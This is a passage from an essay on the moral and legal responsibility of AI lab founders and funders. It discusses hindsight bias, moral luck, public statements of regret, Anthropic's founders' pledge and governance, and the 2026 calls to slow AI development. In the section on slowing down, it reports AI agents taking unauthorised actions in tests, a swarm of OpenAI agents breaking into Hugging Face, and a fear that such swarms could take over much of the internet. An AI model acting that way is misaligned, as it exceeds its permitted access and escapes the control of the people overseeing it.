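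Any list of old warnings makes a disaster look easier to foresee than it was, because whoever compiles the list already knows which warnings to include. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured a similar effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975. Students read a short account of an event such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred, and asked how likely each of the four had been, given the facts in the account.

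In one version, students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of winning, while those who had heard that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons using four events, and every time, people who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had heard of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

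Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and the increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Someone who says today that Open Philanthropy must have known what OpenAI would become is doing much the same thing as the students in the third experiment.

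Fischhoff calculated that hearing an outcome roughly doubled its odds on average, multiplying them by 1.96. Suppose a well-informed person in 2015 would have given a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI would become a rich company racing Google, which is odds of 1 to 9. After learning that it happened, that person would think the chance had been:

1.96 ÷ (1.96 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent

The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and at most it multiplied the odds by 3.5, which would turn the 10 per cent into 28. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, the participants remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. This is a reason to be careful with Tallinn's recollection.

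These figures are well known, but attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a bias of 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, also failed to reproduce the result. The bias is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to justify subtracting ten points from a judgement about OpenAI.

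Hindsight bias makes a result seem more foreseeable than it was. People also think worse of a decision that turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were. In five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students judged medical decisions and gambles. Although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good.

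In one case a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so it was a reasonable choice. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. In the original, the same people judged both good and bad results, which might have helped them guess what the experimenters were testing. Aiyer and colleagues changed that part of the design and still found the bias. Later evidence therefore supports outcome bias more strongly than it supports hindsight bias.

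Both biases can help founders and funders as well as hurt them. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic grew about 260-fold, but that doesn't show his reasoning in 2021 was good, for him or for the world. Fischhoff's students were more likely to call an outcome impossible after hearing that a different one had occurred. So if AI never causes a catastrophe, people will probably come to believe that it never could have, and that those who worried were foolish.

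The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the result. Hoffman described the race years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have influenced him. But picking him out of everyone who wrote about OpenAI in 2017 still relies on hindsight. Alexander's essay is better evidence on this point because Open Philanthropy cited it at the time.

### The same gamble with different results

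Suppose we could get rid of these biases and know exactly what each funder knew. Some philosophers think the result should still count.

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a drunk driver who swerves on to the pavement. If nobody is there, he is guilty of a fairly minor offence, and people reproach him for it. If people are there, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. He was equally reckless in both cases and had no control over who was walking past. Most of us believe that people shouldn't be judged on what they can't control, yet most of us judge the driver who kills more harshly. Luck in how an act turns out is called resultant luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that this counts as moral luck if it is correct to judge the two drivers differently.

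Nagel offers no solution. Kant thought that results could neither add to the worth of a good will nor take anything away from it. Adam Smith found the same idea fair in the abstract, but noticed that hardly anyone keeps to it in a particular case. More recently, Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, has argued that luck in results can partly determine how much blame a person deserves.

Suppose two funders, Maya and Leo, each give $10 million to a different new AI lab. They have read the same warnings and consulted the same people. Each correctly estimates a 1 per cent chance that the lab will cause an accident that kills a thousand people, so each gift adds ten expected deaths. Leo's lab runs out of money and closes, while Maya's causes the accident.

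There is a strong argument that Leo and Maya are equally to blame. The day before the accident, nobody had any reason to trust Leo more than Maya with another $10 million. We learn nothing about her judgement from the accident, because we have assumed her estimate was right.

But Maya, unlike Leo, has helped to cause a thousand deaths. Nagel says the result of a decision like theirs determines what the person has done. If Maya told the bereaved families she was no more to blame than Leo, they would feel she had missed something. Nagel suggests we usually judge people by multiplying how badly they behaved by how serious the result was. Taken literally, this would clear Leo completely, because the harm he caused is zero. But Nagel himself thinks the lucky drunk driver deserves some reproach.

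The most plausible view is that Maya and Leo deserve the same blame but Maya owes more. She owes the families an explanation and whatever repair she can make, while Leo has no families to answer to. Her position is like that of the woman who drove across the farmer's crops, who owed him payment though she had done nothing wrong. This view explains what the bereaved would find missing in Maya's excuse, without judging her a worse person than Leo for an accident that was equally likely to happen to him. It also means we should blame lucky people more than we usually do.

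The funding of OpenAI and Vicarious is a real case a little like Leo's. Critics write about the money that went to OpenAI but rarely about the money that went to Vicarious, the less successful lab where Moskovitz was a director. Perhaps OpenAI was always the bigger risk, since it had better-known researchers. But if paying people to work towards human-level AI was wrong in itself, the backers of Vicarious also did wrong.

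Nagel also describes luck in the situations people face. Someone who lived quietly in Argentina in the 1930s never had to find out whether he would have stood up to the Nazis. Similarly, most people who condemn the early investors in Anthropic were never invited to invest. Wei Dai was invited and refused, so he deserves more credit than someone who feels sure he would have refused.

### Judging a risk before the result is in

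Most of the harm that these founders and funders feared has not happened, but for the worst outcome, it makes no sense to wait and see before judging them. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to blame the people responsible, and if it doesn't, the survivors will be tempted to say that the risk was never serious. If we judged only by results, someone who risked everyone's lives could never be found to have done wrong.

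Waiting also encourages recklessness where the danger is smaller. Suppose a hundred funders each take Maya's gamble on a different lab. The chance of at least one accident is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

If only the unlucky funders face criticism, each funder has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it and therefore little reason to be careful.

Nagel shows that we can partly judge an act before we know its outcome. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs up the stairs, that she has done something terrible if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. We can already make a similar conditional judgment about the founders. Nagel adds that some acts are so risky that no result could make them right. Starting a lab that one believes has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would be such an act, unless it made the danger smaller than it would have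 been without the lab. Most of the founders claimed that their labs would reduce the danger in this way.

We can't fully test this claim, because nobody knows what would have happened without them, but we can ask how carefully they checked it. A funder in 2017 couldn't reasonably be expected to predict ChatGPT, but he could be expected to write down the best objection to his plan and answer it, have the plan examined by someone who disagreed with him and had no friends at the lab, and decide beforehand what would make him stop. None of this costs much. If an independent review of the OpenAI grant had cost $300,000, or 1 per cent of the total, it would have been worth paying for with just over a 1 per cent chance of stopping a grant that would have been wasted. The case for a review is stronger if the grant might do harm.

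By this standard, Open Philanthropy did better than many donors would have. It consulted outsiders, disclosed its personal ties and planned to review the partnership. But judging by what it published, it failed to address the possibility of a race between AI labs, although it had read Alexander and could have read Bostrom. That failure would have been just as serious if OpenAI had gone bankrupt in 2018.

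Someone investing in Anthropic in 2021 needed to take more care, because OpenAI had already shown how a lab founded for safety could change. Tallinn talked to Yudkowsky and pressed for a director he trusted. An investor who saw the company as a case of proliferation should also have decided in advance what would confirm his worry, such as Anthropic releasing a model more capable than its competitors' models, and what he would do in response.

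Thiel and the other first investors in DeepMind had less evidence. They could have heard that AGI might be dangerous, since the founders talked about it, but they had no example of one group worried about AGI founding a lab and another worried group founding a rival.

Fischhoff warned that it is "both unfair and self-defeating" to attack people for mistakes in a fallible system without doing anything to improve it. In his view, people with limited information will sometimes be surprised, and treating every surprise as incompetence teaches them nothing. This is a good reason to be lenient with an early funder who took reasonable care and turned out to be wrong. It is a weaker reason to be lenient with founders who still run their labs. Open Philanthropy had to decide about OpenAI based on what it knew in 2017, but Amodei decides every year whether to build a more powerful model, and each time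 he knows more about what happened after the last one.

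## What founders and funders have said in regret, and what regret obliges them to do

Some of the people who helped start the labs have said they regret their part, while others have defended themselves. It matters what each person regrets, because someone can be sorry that AI has become dangerous or only that somebody else got rich from it.

### Musk's three regrets

Elon Musk has expressed regret about OpenAI at least three times, each time about something different. In May 2023 a CNBC interviewer asked him whether he should have a larger stake in the company, given how much he had put into it. "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," he answered (Berger, 2023, *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT*). He said he had underestimated how profitable OpenAI could become, and compared himself to someone who donates to save the Amazon rainforest and finds he has funded a lumber company. He also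 insisted that OpenAI would not exist without him.

On 29 April 2026 Elon Musk told a federal court in Oakland that he had been "a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup". He was suing OpenAI for turning itself into a business, and later lost. Metz and Isaac report in *Elon Musk says he ‘was a fool’ to provide OpenAI’s early funding* that he also regretted not having been more active before he left in 2018. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026), he said he had at first been enthusiastic about OpenAI, then grew uncertain, and finally stopped trusting it when he decided that its leaders were robbing the charity. He asked whether anyone really wanted Microsoft to control AGI, but his main complaint was that others had grown rich on his donation.

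He came closer to discussing danger that July in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with the magazine's editor. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI. He said these steps had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He thought he could either be sad about that or "join the club", and he agreed that he had joined.

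### Two scientists, and a founder who defends his work

Geoffrey Hinton did not found or fund any of the three labs, but they all build on his research. In an interview that the *New York Times* published on 1 May 2023, as he was leaving Google, he said that part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he was worried about bad actors misusing AI.

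Nineteen months later, in Stockholm to collect a Nobel Prize, Hinton was more exact about his regret. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he denied feeling "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something you know at the time you shouldn't do. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected and he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

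Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the BBC in May 2023, "You could say I feel lost." He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop.

Dario Amodei doesn't regret founding Anthropic. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the lack of easy answers about AI's risks left him with the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could raise standards across the industry. He grants that Anthropic has surely "made many mistakes" in six years, though he doesn't name them, and he thinks its record supports the overall strategy.

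### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of regret without fault in his essay "Moral Luck" (1976). He describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who saw it would wish it had not happened. The driver wishes that too, but he also regrets being the one who did it. Williams called this second feeling agent-regret.

Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him he wasn't to blame, but they would think something was wrong with him if he accepted this too easily and drove on. He will probably want to do something for the family, though he knows nothing could make up for the death. Williams also noticed that a person can feel agent-regret without wishing he had acted differently. He may think he made the best choice open to him and still be pained by the result.

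We can change the story to get two other kinds of regret. If the driver had neglected his brakes, he ought to feel guilty, and an honest statement from him would admit fault. If a garage had lied to him about repairing the brakes, he would be angry with the garage. We would still expect him to think about the child, and we would think less of him if he talked only about the money he had paid the mechanic.

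| Speaker and date | What he regretted | Nearest version of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2023 | Having no stake in OpenAI | The garage lied |
| Musk, April 2026 | Giving OpenAI money and not watching it closely | The garage lied |
| Musk, July 2026 | Speeding up AI without meaning to | No fault |
| Hinton, May 2023 | His life's work, because people could misuse it | No fault |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Not thinking about safety earlier | Between no fault and neglected brakes |
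| Bengio, May 2023 | Not putting safety first | Between no fault and neglected brakes |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Unnamed mistakes, but not the founding | Neglected brakes, in general terms |

Musk's testimony was almost entirely about the garage. When he called himself a fool, he was criticising himself for trusting the wrong people, a failing that mostly hurt him. His remarks to The Economist are closer to agent-regret, though their tone is rather cheerful for that.

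Hinton's second statement closely fits Williams's description, since he would do the same again and still thinks the result may be unfortunate. But Hinton's idea of guilty regret is too narrow. It covers only people who knew they were doing wrong, which leaves out the driver with bad brakes, who failed to check them. Someone who says he should have thought about safety earlier may be admitting the same kind of failure, depending on whether a careful scientist would have thought of it. In the 1980s, when neural networks could do very little, hardly any would have.

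Founders and early funders resemble the innocent driver less than Hinton does. The driver had no idea a child was there. Musk started OpenAI because he feared what AI might do, and Tallinn had feared it for more than a decade when he invested in Anthropic. Someone who knowingly took a risk can't rely on the comfort people offer the driver, and has to show that the risk was worth taking. In DeepMind's story, the person most like the driver may be Yudkowsky, who only introduced a founder to an investor, though he too knew what the company hoped to build.

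### What regret is evidence of

Regret doesn't reliably show who is guilty. The lorry driver feels terrible despite having done nothing wrong, and careful people are probably more likely to torment themselves than careless ones. Regret also follows results, which depend partly on luck. If OpenAI had gone bankrupt in 2018, Musk would not have had the regrets he described in court.

People have other reasons to express regret too. Musk was asking for $150 billion in damages and had to persuade a jury that OpenAI had deceived him. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he was suing to slow down a competitor while his own company improved its chatbot. Musk may have meant what he said, but a plaintiff who says he was a fool to trust the defendant is helping his own case, so we can learn little from his words about what he thinks he did wrong.

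Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose that 30 per cent of founders who did wrong say they regret it, and that 20 per cent of founders who did nothing wrong say so too. (Both figures are invented.) If we begin by thinking a founder is as likely as not to have done wrong, the chance after he expresses regret is:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 60 per cent

If he expresses none, it is:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 47 per cent

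Hearing regret should change our minds a little, and its absence should hardly matter. If conscientious people behave better and regret more, the first figure could fall below half.

The head of a large company also has a practical reason not to confess, since anyone who later sues the company could quote him. Williams's essay suggests a deeper reason. He imagines the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. If Gauguin succeeds, painting gives his life its meaning, and he looks back on his choice as the person it made him, so he can hardly wish he had stayed at home. Amodei has spent six years building Anthropic with his sister and five colleagues, and if starting it was wrong, he may be one of the last people able to feel that.

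### The least that regret requires

What the driver owes depends on whether he was at fault. If he neglected his brakes, he owes the family compensation and an honest account of what he did. If he was blameless, he may owe them nothing in law, though most of us would hope he wrote to them. If the garage lied, he can try to make it pay. In every case, once he knows the brakes are bad, he mustn't drive the lorry again until he has had them repaired. So even a founder who admits no fault, and regrets only how things turned out, has reason not to do the same thing again.

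In May 2023 Musk told CNBC that companies shouldn't profit from AI and that the profit motive could be dangerous. That same year he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is publicly traded. Whether the mistake at OpenAI was letting a lab become a business or speeding up AI by adding another competitor, he has repeated it.

His defence is that AI development seems bound to accelerate whatever he does, so his staying out would have stopped nothing. This is the excuse from replaceability again, and it is stronger for xAI than it was for OpenAI, since by 2023 several companies were already racing. But he also told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thinks the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. If he wouldn't stop the race even if he could, he can't say he joined it only because it couldn't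 be stopped. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, he said the risk wasn't zero but he had decided to look on the bright side.

Some things count in his favour. He says that OpenAI offered him shares after Microsoft's $10 billion investment and that he turned them down because the offer felt like a bribe. If so, he gave up a gain he could easily have taken. He also proposed to The Economist that the heads of the leading labs talk every week or two, and that each lab let its competitors examine new models early. These measures would be useful, and he is in a position to suggest them only because he owns a lab, but that still seems a small benefit to set against starting another one.

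Hinton did better by the same test. He left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and has continued to do so. Leaving was easier for him than for most people, since he was 75 and had already sold his company to Google for $44 million. But it was the right response to the regret he had expressed, because he stopped contributing and used his reputation to warn people.

### Giving the money away

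Many people feel that nobody should get rich by putting others in danger, even with good intentions. A founder who agrees can give up what they gained. All seven founders of Anthropic have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, far more than most rich people promise.

Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, when *Forbes* put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October. It didn't yet include a price, but it listed each founder's shares, which ranged from 231 million for Sam McCandlish to roughly 244 million for Tom Brown, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. On the day of the filing, Fortune said that each founder was already worth $14 billion and that the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion. Mint also cites an estimate that the seven could together hold up to $200 billion after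 the offering.

| Basis of the estimate | All seven founders | 80 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| *Forbes*, January 2026 | About $26 billion | About $21 billion |
| Value when the prospectus came out | About $98 billion | About $78 billion |
| High estimate for the offering | Up to $200 billion | Up to $160 billion |
| Offer price, November 2026 | About $140 billion | About $112 billion |

At the offer price, each founder would keep about $4 billion, more than *Forbes* had estimated their total net worth to be ten months earlier.

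Amodei explained the pledge by writing that the thing to worry about was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and he pointed out that Musk was already richer than John D. Rockefeller had been. That is a good reason to give money away, but it applies equally to people who made their fortunes in other industries. It doesn't imply that the founders owe anything to the people their company has put at risk.

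The motive for giving matters because it affects where the money goes. The founders have promised theirs to philanthropic causes in general. Such gifts wouldn't make up for the danger the founders have added, even though a catastrophe could kill anyone and almost any public cause would therefore reach some of the people at risk. A driver who has hit a child doesn't make it up to the family by paying for a concert hall in their town. The closest thing to repair would be to remove as much danger as one has added, by paying for safety research, independent testing of models, or government capacity to regulate the labs.

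If Tallinn is right that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, even a tenth of the founders' pledge, valued at the offer price, would cover more than eleven years of that spending. The field probably couldn't spend so much well, but the founders know it as well as anybody and could say how much of the pledge they intend for it.

Founders who have pledged to give away their shares could also make the pledge legally binding, as some people have urged, so that it is harder to break. Promising shares they can't yet sell requires no sacrifice now, and people's plans change when they have children or quarrel with their co-founders.

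The pledge also creates an awkward incentive. If Anthropic's shares double in value, the founders will have twice as much to give away, so a founder can tell himself that every commercial success benefits the world. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus makes recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) the core of its business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The charities' money would then come from the process Amodei says worries him most, which he has written must be pursued very carefully, if at all.

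Tallinn has given much less than the founders have pledged, but he has already given it. His listed donations to AI safety came to about $170 million, roughly 1 per cent of what his stake in Anthropic was worth at the offer price. That comparison won't be fair until he can sell his shares, because most of those gifts came from other money, before he could have sold any shares in the public offering. If he then gave 80 per cent of the stake, as the founders have promised to do with theirs, he would give about $12.5 billion. His stated policy of spending the proceeds on safety also ties his gifts to the risk in a way that the founders' pledge doesn't.

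### Keeping control

The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that a majority of Anthropic's seven founders will direct a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on important matters. The founders have promised to give up most of their money, but they can give away billions of dollars' worth of ordinary shares and still control those votes.

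They defend this arrangement by arguing that shareholders who want quick profits would push the company to be less careful. That argument is reasonable, and the prospectus warns buyers that the arrangement may hurt the value of their shares. But it also requires everyone else to trust seven people who stand to keep several billion dollars each. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that we should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. He adds that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about.

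A founder who agreed with Karpf could leave. In most companies, a founder's resignation just makes room for somebody more ambitious, and leaving to start another lab repairs nothing. Resignations could have a different effect at Anthropic. In thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees side with them, but the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. So by staying, the founders keep control from a group they set up to be less tempted by money.

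That doesn't mean the founders ought to leave. The trustees include a former head of the Federal Reserve and a national security expert, and thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the founders are more careful and better informed, the public might be worse off without them. But the founders are poor judges of this, for the same reason Gauguin is a poor judge of whether he should have gone to Tahiti.

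### The calls to slow down

Founders who stay can use their control to slow down, which no donor or small investor could have made them do. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after its AI took unauthorised actions during tests. It was the second of the leading labs to admit to such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

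In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for limiting the pace of AI progress. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and since about that summer it had been advancing drastically faster. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

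The other founders agreed quickly. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay a step towards the "right path forward". None of them said founding his lab had been a mistake.

Musk gave his support but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said companies could still hold back new capabilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents that carried it out were in a test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping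 a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

Amodei's reasoning in September also bears on what he might have to regret. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. But he said calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

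If he is right, and the early labs brought AI forward by a year, safety researchers lost little, because they would have spent most of that extra year with weak models. Governments lost more, since passing laws and training inspectors takes years however good the models are. But his argument counts heavily against anything that shortens the stage AI has now reached, and competition between labs shortens it. He admits in the November essay that a company in the lead "accelerates the field". By his own reasoning, he has more cause to regret pushing Anthropic to the front than to regret founding it.

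Dario Amodei thinks Anthropic has to be near the front because the leader can do most to raise everyone's standards. In recruitment, for example, when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice because they want the job. Thezvi also points out that Amodei admits a company can still influence others from second place, though less strongly. So Amodei could choose to let Anthropic fall behind. It would lose some influence and a great deal of money, and its competitors would have one less reason to hurry.

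### From September to December

Amodei needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but Trump rejected his plan because "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the share offering. The White House did arrange a voluntary accord, which Amodei says recommended steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. Anthropic also began working with its own evaluators.

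In thezvi's reading, the October prospectus says that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter dated 26 November, thezvi records that OpenAI had released two new models, while proposing a way to measure how fast each lab's training was improving.

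On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further than its prospectus suggested. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

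This is the best evidence that the calls to slow down were sincere. It hurt Anthropic's competitive position, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement also came eleven days after the share offering, too late to help sell the shares.

It is a small step, however, compared with the need that Amodei described. Six weeks is about 12 per cent of one year, and he thought it would take a year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Suppose the group that ABC News cited is right that Anthropic was working twice as fast as before. Even if the company had stopped all development for six weeks of the year, the progress it made, compared with the year before, would be:

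2 × (52 − 6) ÷ 52 ≈ 1.8 times as much

The delay didn't stop everything, since smaller research projects continued. A delay at one lab also does little for the field while other labs carry on. It gives Anthropic time to protect its own model, which is useful, but it doesn't give the world the extra year.

Amodei seems to accept this, because most of the November essay is about legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments before each new round of training, let regulators ban a dangerous release, and limit how far AI may improve itself. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI should become. A founder who asks for a law that could stop his own company is offering to give up some of the power that Karpf objects to, but he keeps that power until such a law exists. Amodei has said he will extend the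 delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January. The evaluators can tell the public whether he should be satisfied, but he and his co-founders will decide whether to extend it.

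## What courts, critics and peers have been able to enforce

If Amodei ends the delay too soon, the evaluators can complain, but it is hard to see who could sue him. His company's early funders are even harder to hold liable. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and company law protects investors from having to pay for most of it.

### What an investor can lose

A shareholder normally risks only what she paid for her shares, a rule known as limited liability. Suppose Ana pays $5 million for shares in a lab. There is a 99 per cent chance that the shares will come to be worth $50 million, and a 1 per cent chance that the lab's AI does $10 billion of damage and bankrupts it. (The figures are invented.) On average she can expect to gain:

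0.99 × $50 million − $5 million = $44.5 million

If she had to pay for the damage herself, she could expect to lose:

$5 million + 0.01 × $10,000 million − 0.99 × $50 million = $55.5 million

Limited liability caps investors' losses at the amount they invested, so a company that would be a terrible investment if they had to pay for the harm it caused can be an excellent one. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in any company if managers they had never met could ruin them. But it leaves an early investor with little financial reason to worry about a small chance of enormous harm.

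Courts make two main exceptions to limited liability. They can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay if the owners have abused the company's separate legal existence, for instance by using it as a front for fraud. They can also hold an investor who takes part in a wrong liable for her own actions, as they would anyone else.

The US Supreme Court discussed both exceptions in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the government wanted a company to pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its former subsidiary had run. The Court ruled that a parent company is liable if the veil can be pierced, or if it ran the plant itself and took part in decisions about the pollution. Owning a subsidiary, choosing its directors and supervising it do not by themselves make the parent liable.

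The Court presumes that a director of both companies acts for the subsidiary when he makes its decisions. But the parent in this case also employed an environmental manager who had no post at the subsidiary and was closely involved in how it dealt with toxic waste. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine what he had done.

In *Bestfoods*, the court interpreted a law about pollution but relied on general principles of company law. Under those principles, Tallinn is not liable for what Anthropic does merely because he led its first funding round. When Karnofsky voted as a director of OpenAI, a court would presume that he was acting for OpenAI, which would help to protect Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would have been more exposed if one of its own staff, with no post at OpenAI, had been deciding which models were safe to release. A funder can therefore reduce its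 legal risk by keeping out of safety decisions, even though a cautious investor is supposed to get involved in them.

Record companies and songwriters sued two backers of Napster, a service that let people copy music without paying for it. The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad had invested in Napster and supplied its chief executive, and the media company Bertelsmann had lent it tens of millions of dollars. In *UMG Recordings v. Bertelsmann* (2004), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claims, which alleged that the backers had not only funded Napster but also controlled it and directed the copying. Bertelsmann later settled, paying Universal $60 million in 2006, so no trial established whether it was liable.

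The case against Bertelsmann over its loan to Napster doesn't help much against the early funders of AI labs. A court had already ordered Napster to stop the copying when Bertelsmann made the loan, so Bertelsmann could hardly claim not to know what the complaint was. By contrast, OpenAI in 2017 and Anthropic in 2021 were doing lawful research.

### Founders as defendants

A founder who runs a company is easier to sue than an investor, because people who personally commit or direct a wrong can't avoid liability by saying they did it for the company. Some bereaved families have relied on this rule. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead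 in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman. Their 16-year-old son had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he killed himself. The parents alleged that Altman had cut safety testing short to release a new model sooner. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said the boy had misused the product.

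These suits challenge particular decisions managers made about a product. They do not depend on whether it was wrong to found the company, and an early funder who had nothing to do with the product has little to fear. The threat to founders is also limited, because companies commonly pay their executives' legal costs and a settlement leaves no ruling that later families could cite.

The risk of extinction is even harder to bring to court. A plaintiff in an American federal court has to show a concrete injury, and a small share of that disputed risk is unlikely to count as one.

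### What Musk accused OpenAI of

The largest lawsuit about the founding of an AI lab came from one of its founders. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, then sued again in federal court that August.

Musk originally made 26 claims, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Four were still due for trial against OpenAI and its leaders in April 2026: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom one owes a special duty) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had postponed other claims to a second phase. She had also dismissed three that Musk brought on behalf of the OpenAI non-profit, because he lacked standing (the legal right to bring them).

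Most of the case depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. A donor who gives money to a charity outright loses control of it, but if he gives it in trust for a particular charitable purpose, the charity must use it for that purpose. Californian law requires that the donor showed an intention to create a trust, that the trust holds property, and that it has a charitable purpose. Musk said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and publish its technology. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions.

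Musk had no signed gift agreement containing these terms. He relied mostly on emails and OpenAI's founding documents, and Gonzalez Rogers was unsure about this evidence from the start. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. Fortune (2025) reports that she indicated she would be inclined to block it if a trust existed. But Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as writing that the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up". She also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a business himself.

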